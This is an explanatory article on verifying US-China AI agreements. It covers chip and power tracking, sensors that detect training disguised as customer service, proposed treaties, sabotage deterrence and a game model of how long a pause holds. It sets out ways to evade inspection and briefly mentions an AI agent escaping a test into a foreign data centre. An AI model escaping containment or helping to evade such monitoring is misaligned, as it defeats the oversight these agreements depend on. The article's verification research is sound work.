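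**Electricity records** would identify sites that might be training AI, but inspectors would have to visit those sites or find other evidence to confirm it. Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres use more than 10 MW, and so do many cryptocurrency mines and factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. The records would also be available only if the host country's utilities cooperated.

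**Chip counts** are currently too incomplete to help much. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that closer study could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a hundred sites like this one. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

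Together, these methods would probably find the site if the country did nothing to conceal it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 chips, but they cannot rule out that a country that tried hard would succeed, even at that size. Whistleblowers and spies would then matter most, because people have to build and run the site.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that cap training runs, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days takes about 320,000 chips and 320 MW, which would be very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time takes about 320 chips, which would fit in a few shipping containers. The stricter limit offers more protection on paper but is far harder to enforce against hidden sites.

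### Better algorithms and smaller sites

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations today and the requirement halves every year. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run would fall from 320,000 to 10,000 in five years, and to about 1,250 in eight. If the requirement fell by two thirds a year, the number of chips would reach 10,000 in a little over three years. Faster chips would shorten these periods. To keep prohibiting the same capability, the agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and every reduction would bring more companies and countries under inspection.

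Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on compute can delay a capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments that needed more time could also restrict chip production or large experiments on new algorithms. This approach is reasonable for an agreement meant to last a few years, but it offers little to anyone who wants a permanent ban.

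Dividing the work among several sites causes a similar problem. A site with 1,000 chips draws about 1 MW and can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, so satellites are unlikely to identify it. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but the technique is improving, and a cheating government may not care about the inefficiency. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips rather than buildings, and they warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues add that interviews and chip tracking still work when sites are small, and that a very widely scattered project would probably need many accomplices.

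These replies are convincing for chips that governments have tracked since they left the factory, but much weaker for the million or so that nobody can locate. An agreement that begins before governments have found most of those chips would have to tolerate a lot of uncertainty, at least until the chips become obsolete.

### Research disguised as customer service

A developer could also train a forbidden model at a declared site and record the work as customer service. This worry was mostly theoretical when the two studies appeared, but researchers have since tested ways to detect such false records.

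In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a program only on current recorded while the chip was idle, reading customers' questions or writing answers, and the program then flagged anything else. In a continuous test, Kimpson alternated declared customer service with short bursts of training. The program detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

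Still, the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms during real customer service. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 monitored chips. Inspectors might cope by responding only when many chips trigger alarms together, as would probably happen in a large training run, but Kimpson did not test this. The model was also tiny, and a real provider runs many models, so inspectors would have to record the normal patterns of each. Inspectors would need to witness the recordings, because a developer that secretly trained a model during them could teach the program to ignore training.

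An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions before anyone makes an accusation.

Other programs learn to recognise training itself. Kimpson describes two studies from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, whose programs were 97% and 98% accurate. When training was disguised in a way the programs had not learned, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first study and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp then added another test, which raised their detection rate to at least 98%. The results are encouraging, but the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a government with years to prepare would be harder to detect.

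Inspectors could not use any of these sensors to determine whether a model was writing code for a customer or for the developer's own research team. To find out, they need to know where the model's answers go. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a *hash* of everything that passes, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors keep the hashes, and can later pick one and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors.

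The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, because the operator can watch every hash that goes to the inspectors. It would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building unnoticed, though it would not stop the work itself. Combined with a cloud provider's billing records, it might show that much of the supposed customer traffic went to the developer's own staff. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device yet, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

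### Tests between parties that do not trust each other

Checking capability or safety practice means examining the model itself, which its developer will want to keep secret. Some AI chips already support *confidential computing*, which lets two parties combine encrypted data in a program they have both approved. A tester can then question a model without seeing the model itself or showing the developer the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential computing. Even if the test is perfectly secure, its questions may miss the capability that matters.

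The pilot involved a company and a government on good terms. The United States and China would each have to assume that the other was trying to steal the model or rig the test, and nobody has publicly tried these methods under such conditions. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on monitoring devices attached to chips, which would buy about 140 Nvidia H100s.

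Export controls could provide practice in verifying compliance before there is a treaty. The United States already wants to know whether the chips it sells abroad stay with their approved buyers, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using these checks to test methods for later agreements. It rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of how much compute cloud providers supply to each customer as novel. Foreign buyers have a strong reason to cooperate because they want more chips. China would have less reason to admit American inspectors unless it could also inspect American data centres.

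## Proposed agreements between the United States and China

Before inspectors can check an AI agreement, governments have to decide what it should limit. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow frontier development so that superintelligence arrives only around 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants governments to halt frontier development, perhaps for decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting frontier development continue in countries whose safety rules an international agency has certified. Governments could also give all frontier development to a single international project, much as the Baruch Plan would have put atomic energy under one authority.

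| | Plan A | MIRI's halt | Agency and chip agreement | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The capability of new models, under a ceiling that rises over time | Large training runs and research into better AI methods | Chip imports by countries without certified rules | Frontier development outside the project |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then others with little say | The United States and China, then nearly every country | Probably the United States and its allies | Ideally every country that could build frontier models |
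| Who enforces it | Each side's inspectors, and a power to disable the rival's newest chips | A council led by the two countries, through sanctions and stronger measures | Countries that export chips, using the agency's findings | The project and its member governments |
| What companies must do | Publish their methods and train models only at inspected sites | Stop frontier training and keep their chips at monitored sites | Report training runs and accept audits and tests | Join the project or give up frontier work |
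| How it ends | With superintelligence, once AI is reliably aligned | When safety research has succeeded for years | No planned end | When its members agree to dissolve it |

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year story of what governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not intervene. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes an American government that makes only good choices, but is meant to show every other country behaving realistically. The story therefore gives some reason to think China might accept a deal, but no reason to think the United States would.

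The two governments reach their deal in 2029. It then proceeds in stages:

1. Each country declares its compute, and both stop training new models while they work out the rules.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's.
3. Companies resume training below a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights secret.
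4. In 2035 the two countries pause at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, if everyone is confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Work on superintelligence then restarts.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. By Epoch AI's count of the world's chips, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000. That is well below the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten expected to remain untraced, but governments can demand records that outside researchers cannot.

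Plan A lets both countries build many more data centres during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be faster than the one it had stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this matters little to someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely. But for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, the deal could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

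The plan relies on *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If either country saw the other break the deal, it could disable the other's chips by stopping the messages.

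This would discourage cheating, but it could also make a crisis more dangerous. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a government might be tempted to seize or destroy such exposed data centres before its rival acts. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because submarines and other protected weapons survive a first strike, so neither side has to act on the first alarm.

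The two governments also need a way to settle disputes before they start disabling chips. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid this kind of bargaining. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to propose a better procedure.

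The critic is right that the missing procedure makes the plan harder to sign. Each government would be giving its rival the power to cripple much of its economy, and would want to know what could lead the rival to use that power. The plan could refer disputes to a joint technical panel with a fixed time to report, and bar both sides from disabling anything during that time. This would at least prevent a dispute over one technique from becoming an emergency.

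### MIRI's off switch and halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. They call the ability an *off switch*, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that governments would need to jointly halt frontier AI. People who disagree about the danger could still support building the off switch. Barnett and Scher themselves want governments to use it.

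*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. Some existing models were trained with more operations than the ban would allow, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with that many operations.

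Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore do modest work in private, but a secret training run large enough to be banned would take too long to be useful.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so much of it could be monitored through interviews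 and whistleblowers.

The ban on research is the hardest part of the treaty to defend. A mathematician may discover a better training method while working on something else, and governments would have to decide whether she could publish it. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. But if research continued freely, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

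A council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then could use other means to disrupt the work. The halt would end after safety researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments had controls against misuse and a monitored international project to resume development. So MIRI's halt could eventually lead to a version of the single project.

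Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. After that point, developers could make progress by running existing models, and limits on training would no longer be enough. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already helping to build its successors. A halt signed now might therefore need the intrusive controls on the use of existing models that the draft was meant to avoid.

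### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield's International AI Agency would have three tasks, like the IAEA's: setting safety standards, checking that countries follow them, and helping countries use AI for peaceful purposes. National rules that follow these standards would first require developers to notify their governments of large training runs, report how they use their data centres and accept outside tests. Later, developers might need approval before training or releasing a model.

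The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to adopt these rules. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had certified. A country that lost its certificate could keep the chips it had, but they would soon be out of date. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

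Belfield sees advantages in including China, since members might otherwise hold back while an outsider ignored the rules. But he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at chip controls and American fears of espionage. An agency without China could stop allies from competing to offer the weakest rules, but it would not restrain the main race, between the United States and China. China could in principle gain access to chips by meeting the agency's standards, a better offer than a permanent ban. But it would have to accept rules written by its rivals, and it has been trying to make its own chips instead.

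The scheme also depends on Washington withholding chips consistently. If an American president sells them to an uncertified country in exchange for a trade concession, other countries have less reason to submit to inspections. Belfield also assumes that training the best models will keep requiring more compute, and accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if it didn't.

### A single international project

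In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's research. Companies could still sell narrower AI products, but developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to give up their frontier research or move it into the consortium.

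Like Belfield's allied partnership, the consortium would reduce competition among its members. It would also simplify inspection. Any large frontier training run outside the project would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was safe.

Voting would be a serious difficulty. The Baruch Plan would have abolished the veto for punishing violators, which Washington and Beijing would probably both reject today. A veto over building more capable models would do less harm than a veto over punishment, because a deadlock would stop development rather than let a violator continue. The project could therefore require both countries to approve each new step, but allow either to suspend its own participation and shut down shared machines if it found a breach.

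Scientists from both countries would also learn everything the project discovered. A member that left could bring its scientists home and start its own programme with the best available methods. A single project is therefore safest if its members also control chips outside it, as they would under MIRI's treaty, because training a frontier model takes chips as well as knowledge.

### Deterrence without a treaty

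Rival states might restrain each other without signing an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might hack a training run to corrupt it or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War expectation that a nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation. Unlike retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to happen before the AI project succeeds.

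Each state must be able to see what its rival is building in time to stop it. Large data centres are easy to spot, but the important step may be a new algorithm inside one of them. In the AI Futures Project's default forecast, superintelligence arrives two months after AI that outperforms top experts at everything, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. If spies took six weeks to confirm that a rival had reached the earlier stage, their government would have about two weeks left to act.

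Barnett and Scher point out that developers' security would have to be good enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let a rival state see and sabotage the work. A developer that improved its security to protect everyone from the theft of its models could therefore weaken deterrence. Governments could avoid this problem by openly showing each other their projects, but that requires cooperation.

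**Red lines.** A bid for dominance through AI is harder to recognize than a missile launch, which is fairly unambiguous and shows up on radar. American companies build more capable models every few months to make money, and no particular model is obviously a bid for dominance. The critic of Plan A compares the situation to a nuclear standoff in which the only warning of a launch comes from a panel of experts who usually disagree.

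False alarms would be common if real bids were rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that a rival's intelligence service identifies 80% of them but wrongly suspects 10% of the others. It would flag 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false, and a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

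**Escalation.** A state might tolerate a hacked training run, particularly if it could not prove who was responsible, but it would be much less likely to tolerate missile strikes on its territory. The victim of a small attack might also move its work underground, leaving its rival to choose between a larger attack and none. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under an international halt. These are their own judgements, and they favour a halt, but repeated sabotage between nuclear powers seems unlikely to be safer than an agreement that both wanted.

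The incidents of 2026 add another danger. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and entered a Chinese data centre, China could mistake it for the start of a sabotage campaign. A channel for communicating about incidents would be more important under deterrence, because each side would already expect attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making deterrence more stable by agreeing in advance how each side would respond to particular actions, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspections. These measures would help, but two governments that had agreed on responses and inspections would already have much of a treaty. The threat of sabotage is also meant to deter a state from pulling ahead, so neither the United States nor China would have a reason to attack if both advanced at the same speed while neglecting safety. Both could then lose control of their systems.

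Even so, some fear of sabotage probably exists whatever governments sign. That fear may be most useful for making a treaty look attractive by comparison. Plan A already relies on a controlled version of the threat, in which each side agrees beforehand how the other can disable its chips.

### What other countries would get

Suppose Brazil wants 20,000 advanced chips to run AI services for its hospitals and banks. Under Belfield's agreement, it would pass a law on frontier AI, let the agency check how well the law worked, and then buy the chips. Under MIRI's agreement, it would put the chips in a monitored data centre, where they could run existing models but not train a new frontier model. Under Plan A, it might host a data centre, use the AI systems inside it and receive a share of the wealth they produced.

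Most countries would give up little by accepting such terms, since they have no frontier developer and could not easily create one, and they would gain some protection from other countries' mistakes. Countries that refused could lose access to chips, and MIRI's treaty would add sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China must bring in nearly every other country, because a deal between only the two would last perhaps a couple of years before another country reached the frontier.

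But the bargain would divide countries into those that make the rules and those that follow them. Alexander describes the other members of Plan A as observers with less than a real vote. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, to resent conditions on their purchases. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division, and many countries without nuclear weapons still complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

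Countries that supply something essential could ask for more. The Netherlands could demand a vote in return for controlling its exports of chip-making machines, and Taiwan could ask for security guarantees. Canada and Mongolia would have an even stronger case, because Plan A would make their territory a target in any dispute between the superpowers. Friedman complains that the plan treats the two countries as convenient locations. Money and jobs might not persuade their voters.

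A promise of future benefits is also easy to break. Once a country has dismantled its own programme, the leading powers could charge more for access or withdraw it after a dispute. Members could reduce this risk by delivering chips in stages as each country met its obligations, and by placing some of the data centres under international control.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the United States' technological lead, which gives Americans who expect to win the race a reason to refuse it. They reply that the lead is of little use if superintelligence kills everyone, and that an American pause without China would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This should persuade people who share their estimate of the danger, but people who consider the risk small would see the treaty as giving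 up a valuable lead for very little. Plan A also predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which have the most power and money to lose.

A freeze on training would leave the United States with better models and more chips to run them on, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as a way to keep their country in second place. Plan A tries to meet this objection with a common ceiling and published algorithms, which would let China catch up. Alexander calls the result an enforced tie, which should appeal to the country that is behind.

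An agreement would appeal less to a country that expects to win the race anyway. The critic of Plan A puts the American lead at about eight months, but notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other areas, so Beijing may not believe that it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat. The plan's author replied that if China caught up, Washington would have more reason to want a deal. Both may be right, which suggests that the best time to negotiate is while neither government is confident of winning.

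**Abuse of power.** Governments would gain access to computers that most businesses and many private conversations might depend on, in order to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. According to the critic, Plan A would guarantee that providers kept no records for the equivalent of only 100,000 H100 chips, and would allow the equivalent of 100 billion to run without that guarantee. If both categories reached their limits, about a millionth of this computing would have guaranteed privacy.

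The author answered that Plan A would still work with far more private use. Scher and colleagues add that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That risk is a good argument for some public control, but it does not show that the controls must include access to everyone's conversations. A reader warned that the two governments could adopt the inspections and drop the privacy rules, since both would gain power by doing so. Privacy would be safer if the monitoring equipment could not read customers' messages at all, because a later government could not then gain access just by changing the policy.

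**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it on their own chips and remove its safeguards. Plan A would stop companies from releasing the weights of frontier models, because terrorists could use them to design biological weapons and a secret project could use them to speed up its research. Chinese companies would give up more than American ones, because many of them have won users abroad by giving their models away. The ban would also make other countries depend on a few providers.

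Plan A's author told the critic that the plan would still work reasonably well without this ban. But the plan warns that a secret project with sufficiently capable weights could reach superintelligence very quickly, so dropping the ban looks risky for the most capable models. A compromise would be to allow the release of models well below the ceiling after testing what people could do with them by removing the safeguards, although weights could not be recalled once people had downloaded them.

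### Where the two governments stand

Neither government had publicly adopted any of these designs by early December 2026. Trump opposes global regulation but accepts moderate safety rules. That leaves room for a limited bilateral deal, but very little for MIRI's council or a single project. Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations, so it might welcome an international agency in principle, but not one that American allies created without China. It also objects to chip controls, which Belfield's agreement depends on.

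Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Regulating first would need no treaty and would show China that the United States was willing to slow itself down, but it would restrict American companies before China had promised anything.

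Plan A, MIRI's treaty and the Secure Chips Agreement all require a record of where advanced chips are, so their supporters could back the same registry while disagreeing about what should follow. Each government could build one for its own territory now and exchange only totals at first. Exact locations would give each side a list of targets, which is a good reason to withhold them until the two governments agree on what they will get in return.

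## How long an agreed pause can hold

Plan A's pause would last five years and MIRI's halt could last for decades, so both countries would have to keep their promises while the chips needed to break them became more plentiful. Gan studies this problem in the November 2026 working paper that contains the catch-up formula. Nobody can measure what governments think AI leadership is worth, so he chose the values in his model, and its dates are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts.

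In his scenario, a long pause is much safer than a short one. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, it falls to 27%, and after 24 months to 7%. But if the first country to finish cannot end the danger from the other, the chance is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

### The agreement game

Suppose two countries have agreed to pause, and one is six months ahead of the other. At a review date, each decides whether to keep the agreement or secretly resume work. The table gives the payoffs before monitoring costs.

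| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Gan values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at a further 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country whose breakout succeeds gets all the control, for a payoff of 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

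Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by breaking out and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both paused.

Now suppose that inspectors look for breakouts. Their effort *m* is the average number of findings a month they would make if a country were cheating. The chance that they catch a breakout within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing pays more than waiting, and the cheater gets only 1.0. If they don't, it gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

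1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5, which gives *m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

With a response window of 12 months, **deterrence** therefore requires at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept it. Each pays 27*m* in advance, and signs only if pausing is still at least as good as racing:

2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0, which gives *m* ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

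This is the **consent** condition. Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/*w* is no more than 0.056, so the shortest workable window is about 6.9 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain by pausing.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out of the pause later has more compute to cover the same distance, so it catches up in less time. The leader has to detect the breakout and restart before the follower catches up.

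| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.9 months and cooperation fails. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but each country would lose 1.8 to monitoring and gain only 1.5 in return, so both would rather race.

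Throughout this time, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. A government that watched only this gap would think it was as safe as on the first day. The Iran deal kept breakout time at about a year partly by limiting centrifuges, but this pause does not limit chips.

### What changes the date

| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
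| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the shortest workable window to about 3.4 months. From month 31.8, a new breakout would not succeed before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, so in this case the agreement does not fail at month 31.8. Doubling the cost raises the shortest workable window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the window the countries have even at the start.

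**Matched safety research** means the follower does as much safety research as the leader for as long as both keep the agreement. In Gan's scenario, this reduces the risk left after a 36-month pause by about a third. He applies the same reduction to the game's 10% risk, which raises the payoff from pausing together to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and the countries can afford more monitoring, so the pause can hold longer. This extra time disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

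A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts six months behind. It relies on its own research, which, unlike copying, does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement can therefore start only if monitoring becomes much cheaper, though halving the cost would be enough.

This is awkward for Plan A, which would let China catch up, because a closer rival leaves less time to respond to cheating.

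### Deterrence with a 68% chance of failure

The minimum level of monitoring gives inspectors only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. This is enough to deter cheating in the game because a cheater gains 0.7 if the breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it, compared with keeping the agreement. The expected gain and the expected loss are both about 0.48, so a cheater gains nothing on average.

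But a government may misjudge its chances, or a new leader may want control more than the old one did. If a government breaks out of the pause anyway, it has a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late. To reduce that chance to 10%, monitoring would have to detect breakouts at a rate of about 0.19 a month over a 12-month window. Each country would lose 5.2 from that much monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would accept, the chance of escaping detection is 51%.

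Few governments would be comfortable relying on those odds against a rival. They would probably demand more monitoring than deterrence requires, so the cost of monitoring may matter even more than the dates above suggest.

### How far to trust the model

The game treats a follower that overtakes a paused leader as having won, but in Gan's own scenario the leader can still finish first. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the follower takes the lead, but the leader finishes first, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability. Unless a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack, the breakout isn't decisive and this follower has little reason to cheat.

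The leader might cheat too. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If that response time shrinks in the same way, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4. He finds that the agreement would still hold until month 18.9 if the leader had to complete the most advanced AI before its breakout became decisive.

**Security losses.** The model's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's main worry, that inspections reveal how to attack a country. Suppose each country also loses 0.5 in security from inspections. The most monitoring they would accept then falls to 0.037 findings a month, the shortest workable window rises to 10.3 months, and the agreement fails before month six. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same trade-off to AI and argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely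 to succeed, but that states could still control the development of superintelligence without an ideal balance between transparency and security. In Gan's game, the gains from pausing would have to cover the loss of security for this to work.

Greater danger does not necessarily make the agreement easier to keep. The game's 40% risk from racing is half the 80% in Gan's scenario. When he uses the scenario's risks, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made racing safe enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. If racing carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only a few days. Halving the cost of monitoring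 extends it to about five months.

Even when both conditions hold, each country will race after signing if it expects the other to. Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which trust still matters. At the minimum level of monitoring, any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. Halfway between that minimum and the most monitoring both would accept, a country does better by keeping the agreement only if it thinks its rival is at least 54% likely to keep it too. More monitoring therefore helps the agreement withstand doubt, as well as making cheating riskier.

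Some of Gan's assumptions matter less. Doubling the time AI development takes at full speed, from 18 months to 36, moves the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The basic mechanism also seems sound, since a growing stock of usable compute shortens any breakout that depends on compute. But how long a pause would hold depends mainly on values and costs that nobody knows.

### Limiting the growth of compute

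If both countries stopped adding usable compute, the window would no longer shrink for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt the production of advanced chips if necessary, because so few factories make them. Chips already in monitored data centres could also stay switched off, with inspectors checking that nobody turns them on. Better algorithms could still shrink the window, so the agreement would also have to restrict work on them.

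Plan A would instead increase the world's compute about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and by 2040 it could take less than a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use, and a cheater could start using them immediately.

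*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of Plan A's co-authors, defends the extra compute. Some safer methods, such as making a model reason in text that people can read, are less efficient, and more chips would let developers use them without giving up capability. Chips are also easier to guard than algorithms, which could leak to a secret project.

Forethought accepts these advantages and is unsure which approach is safer. Still, it would start by limiting hardware, because governments could allow more chips later if needed, but persuading countries to destroy valuable data centres would be much harder. This is a good argument for starting with a limit, particularly while nobody knows how quickly inspectors could catch a breakout.

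### Reviews, responses and restarts

A fixed deadline for detecting cheating becomes less useful as the time a follower needs to catch up shrinks. Suppose inspectors must detect any breakout within ten months. This is fast enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that breaks out after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up. The countries should therefore recalculate the catch-up time at each review date and tighten the deadline. They should also agree beforehand on what would justify relaxing the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear which conditions should justify this.

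An agreed pause can also last longer if the leader prepares its response in advance. In Gan's model, each additional month the leader would take to restart shortens the agreement's life by about four months. The leader could keep a research team and a training plan ready, but these preparations would make it easier to cheat.

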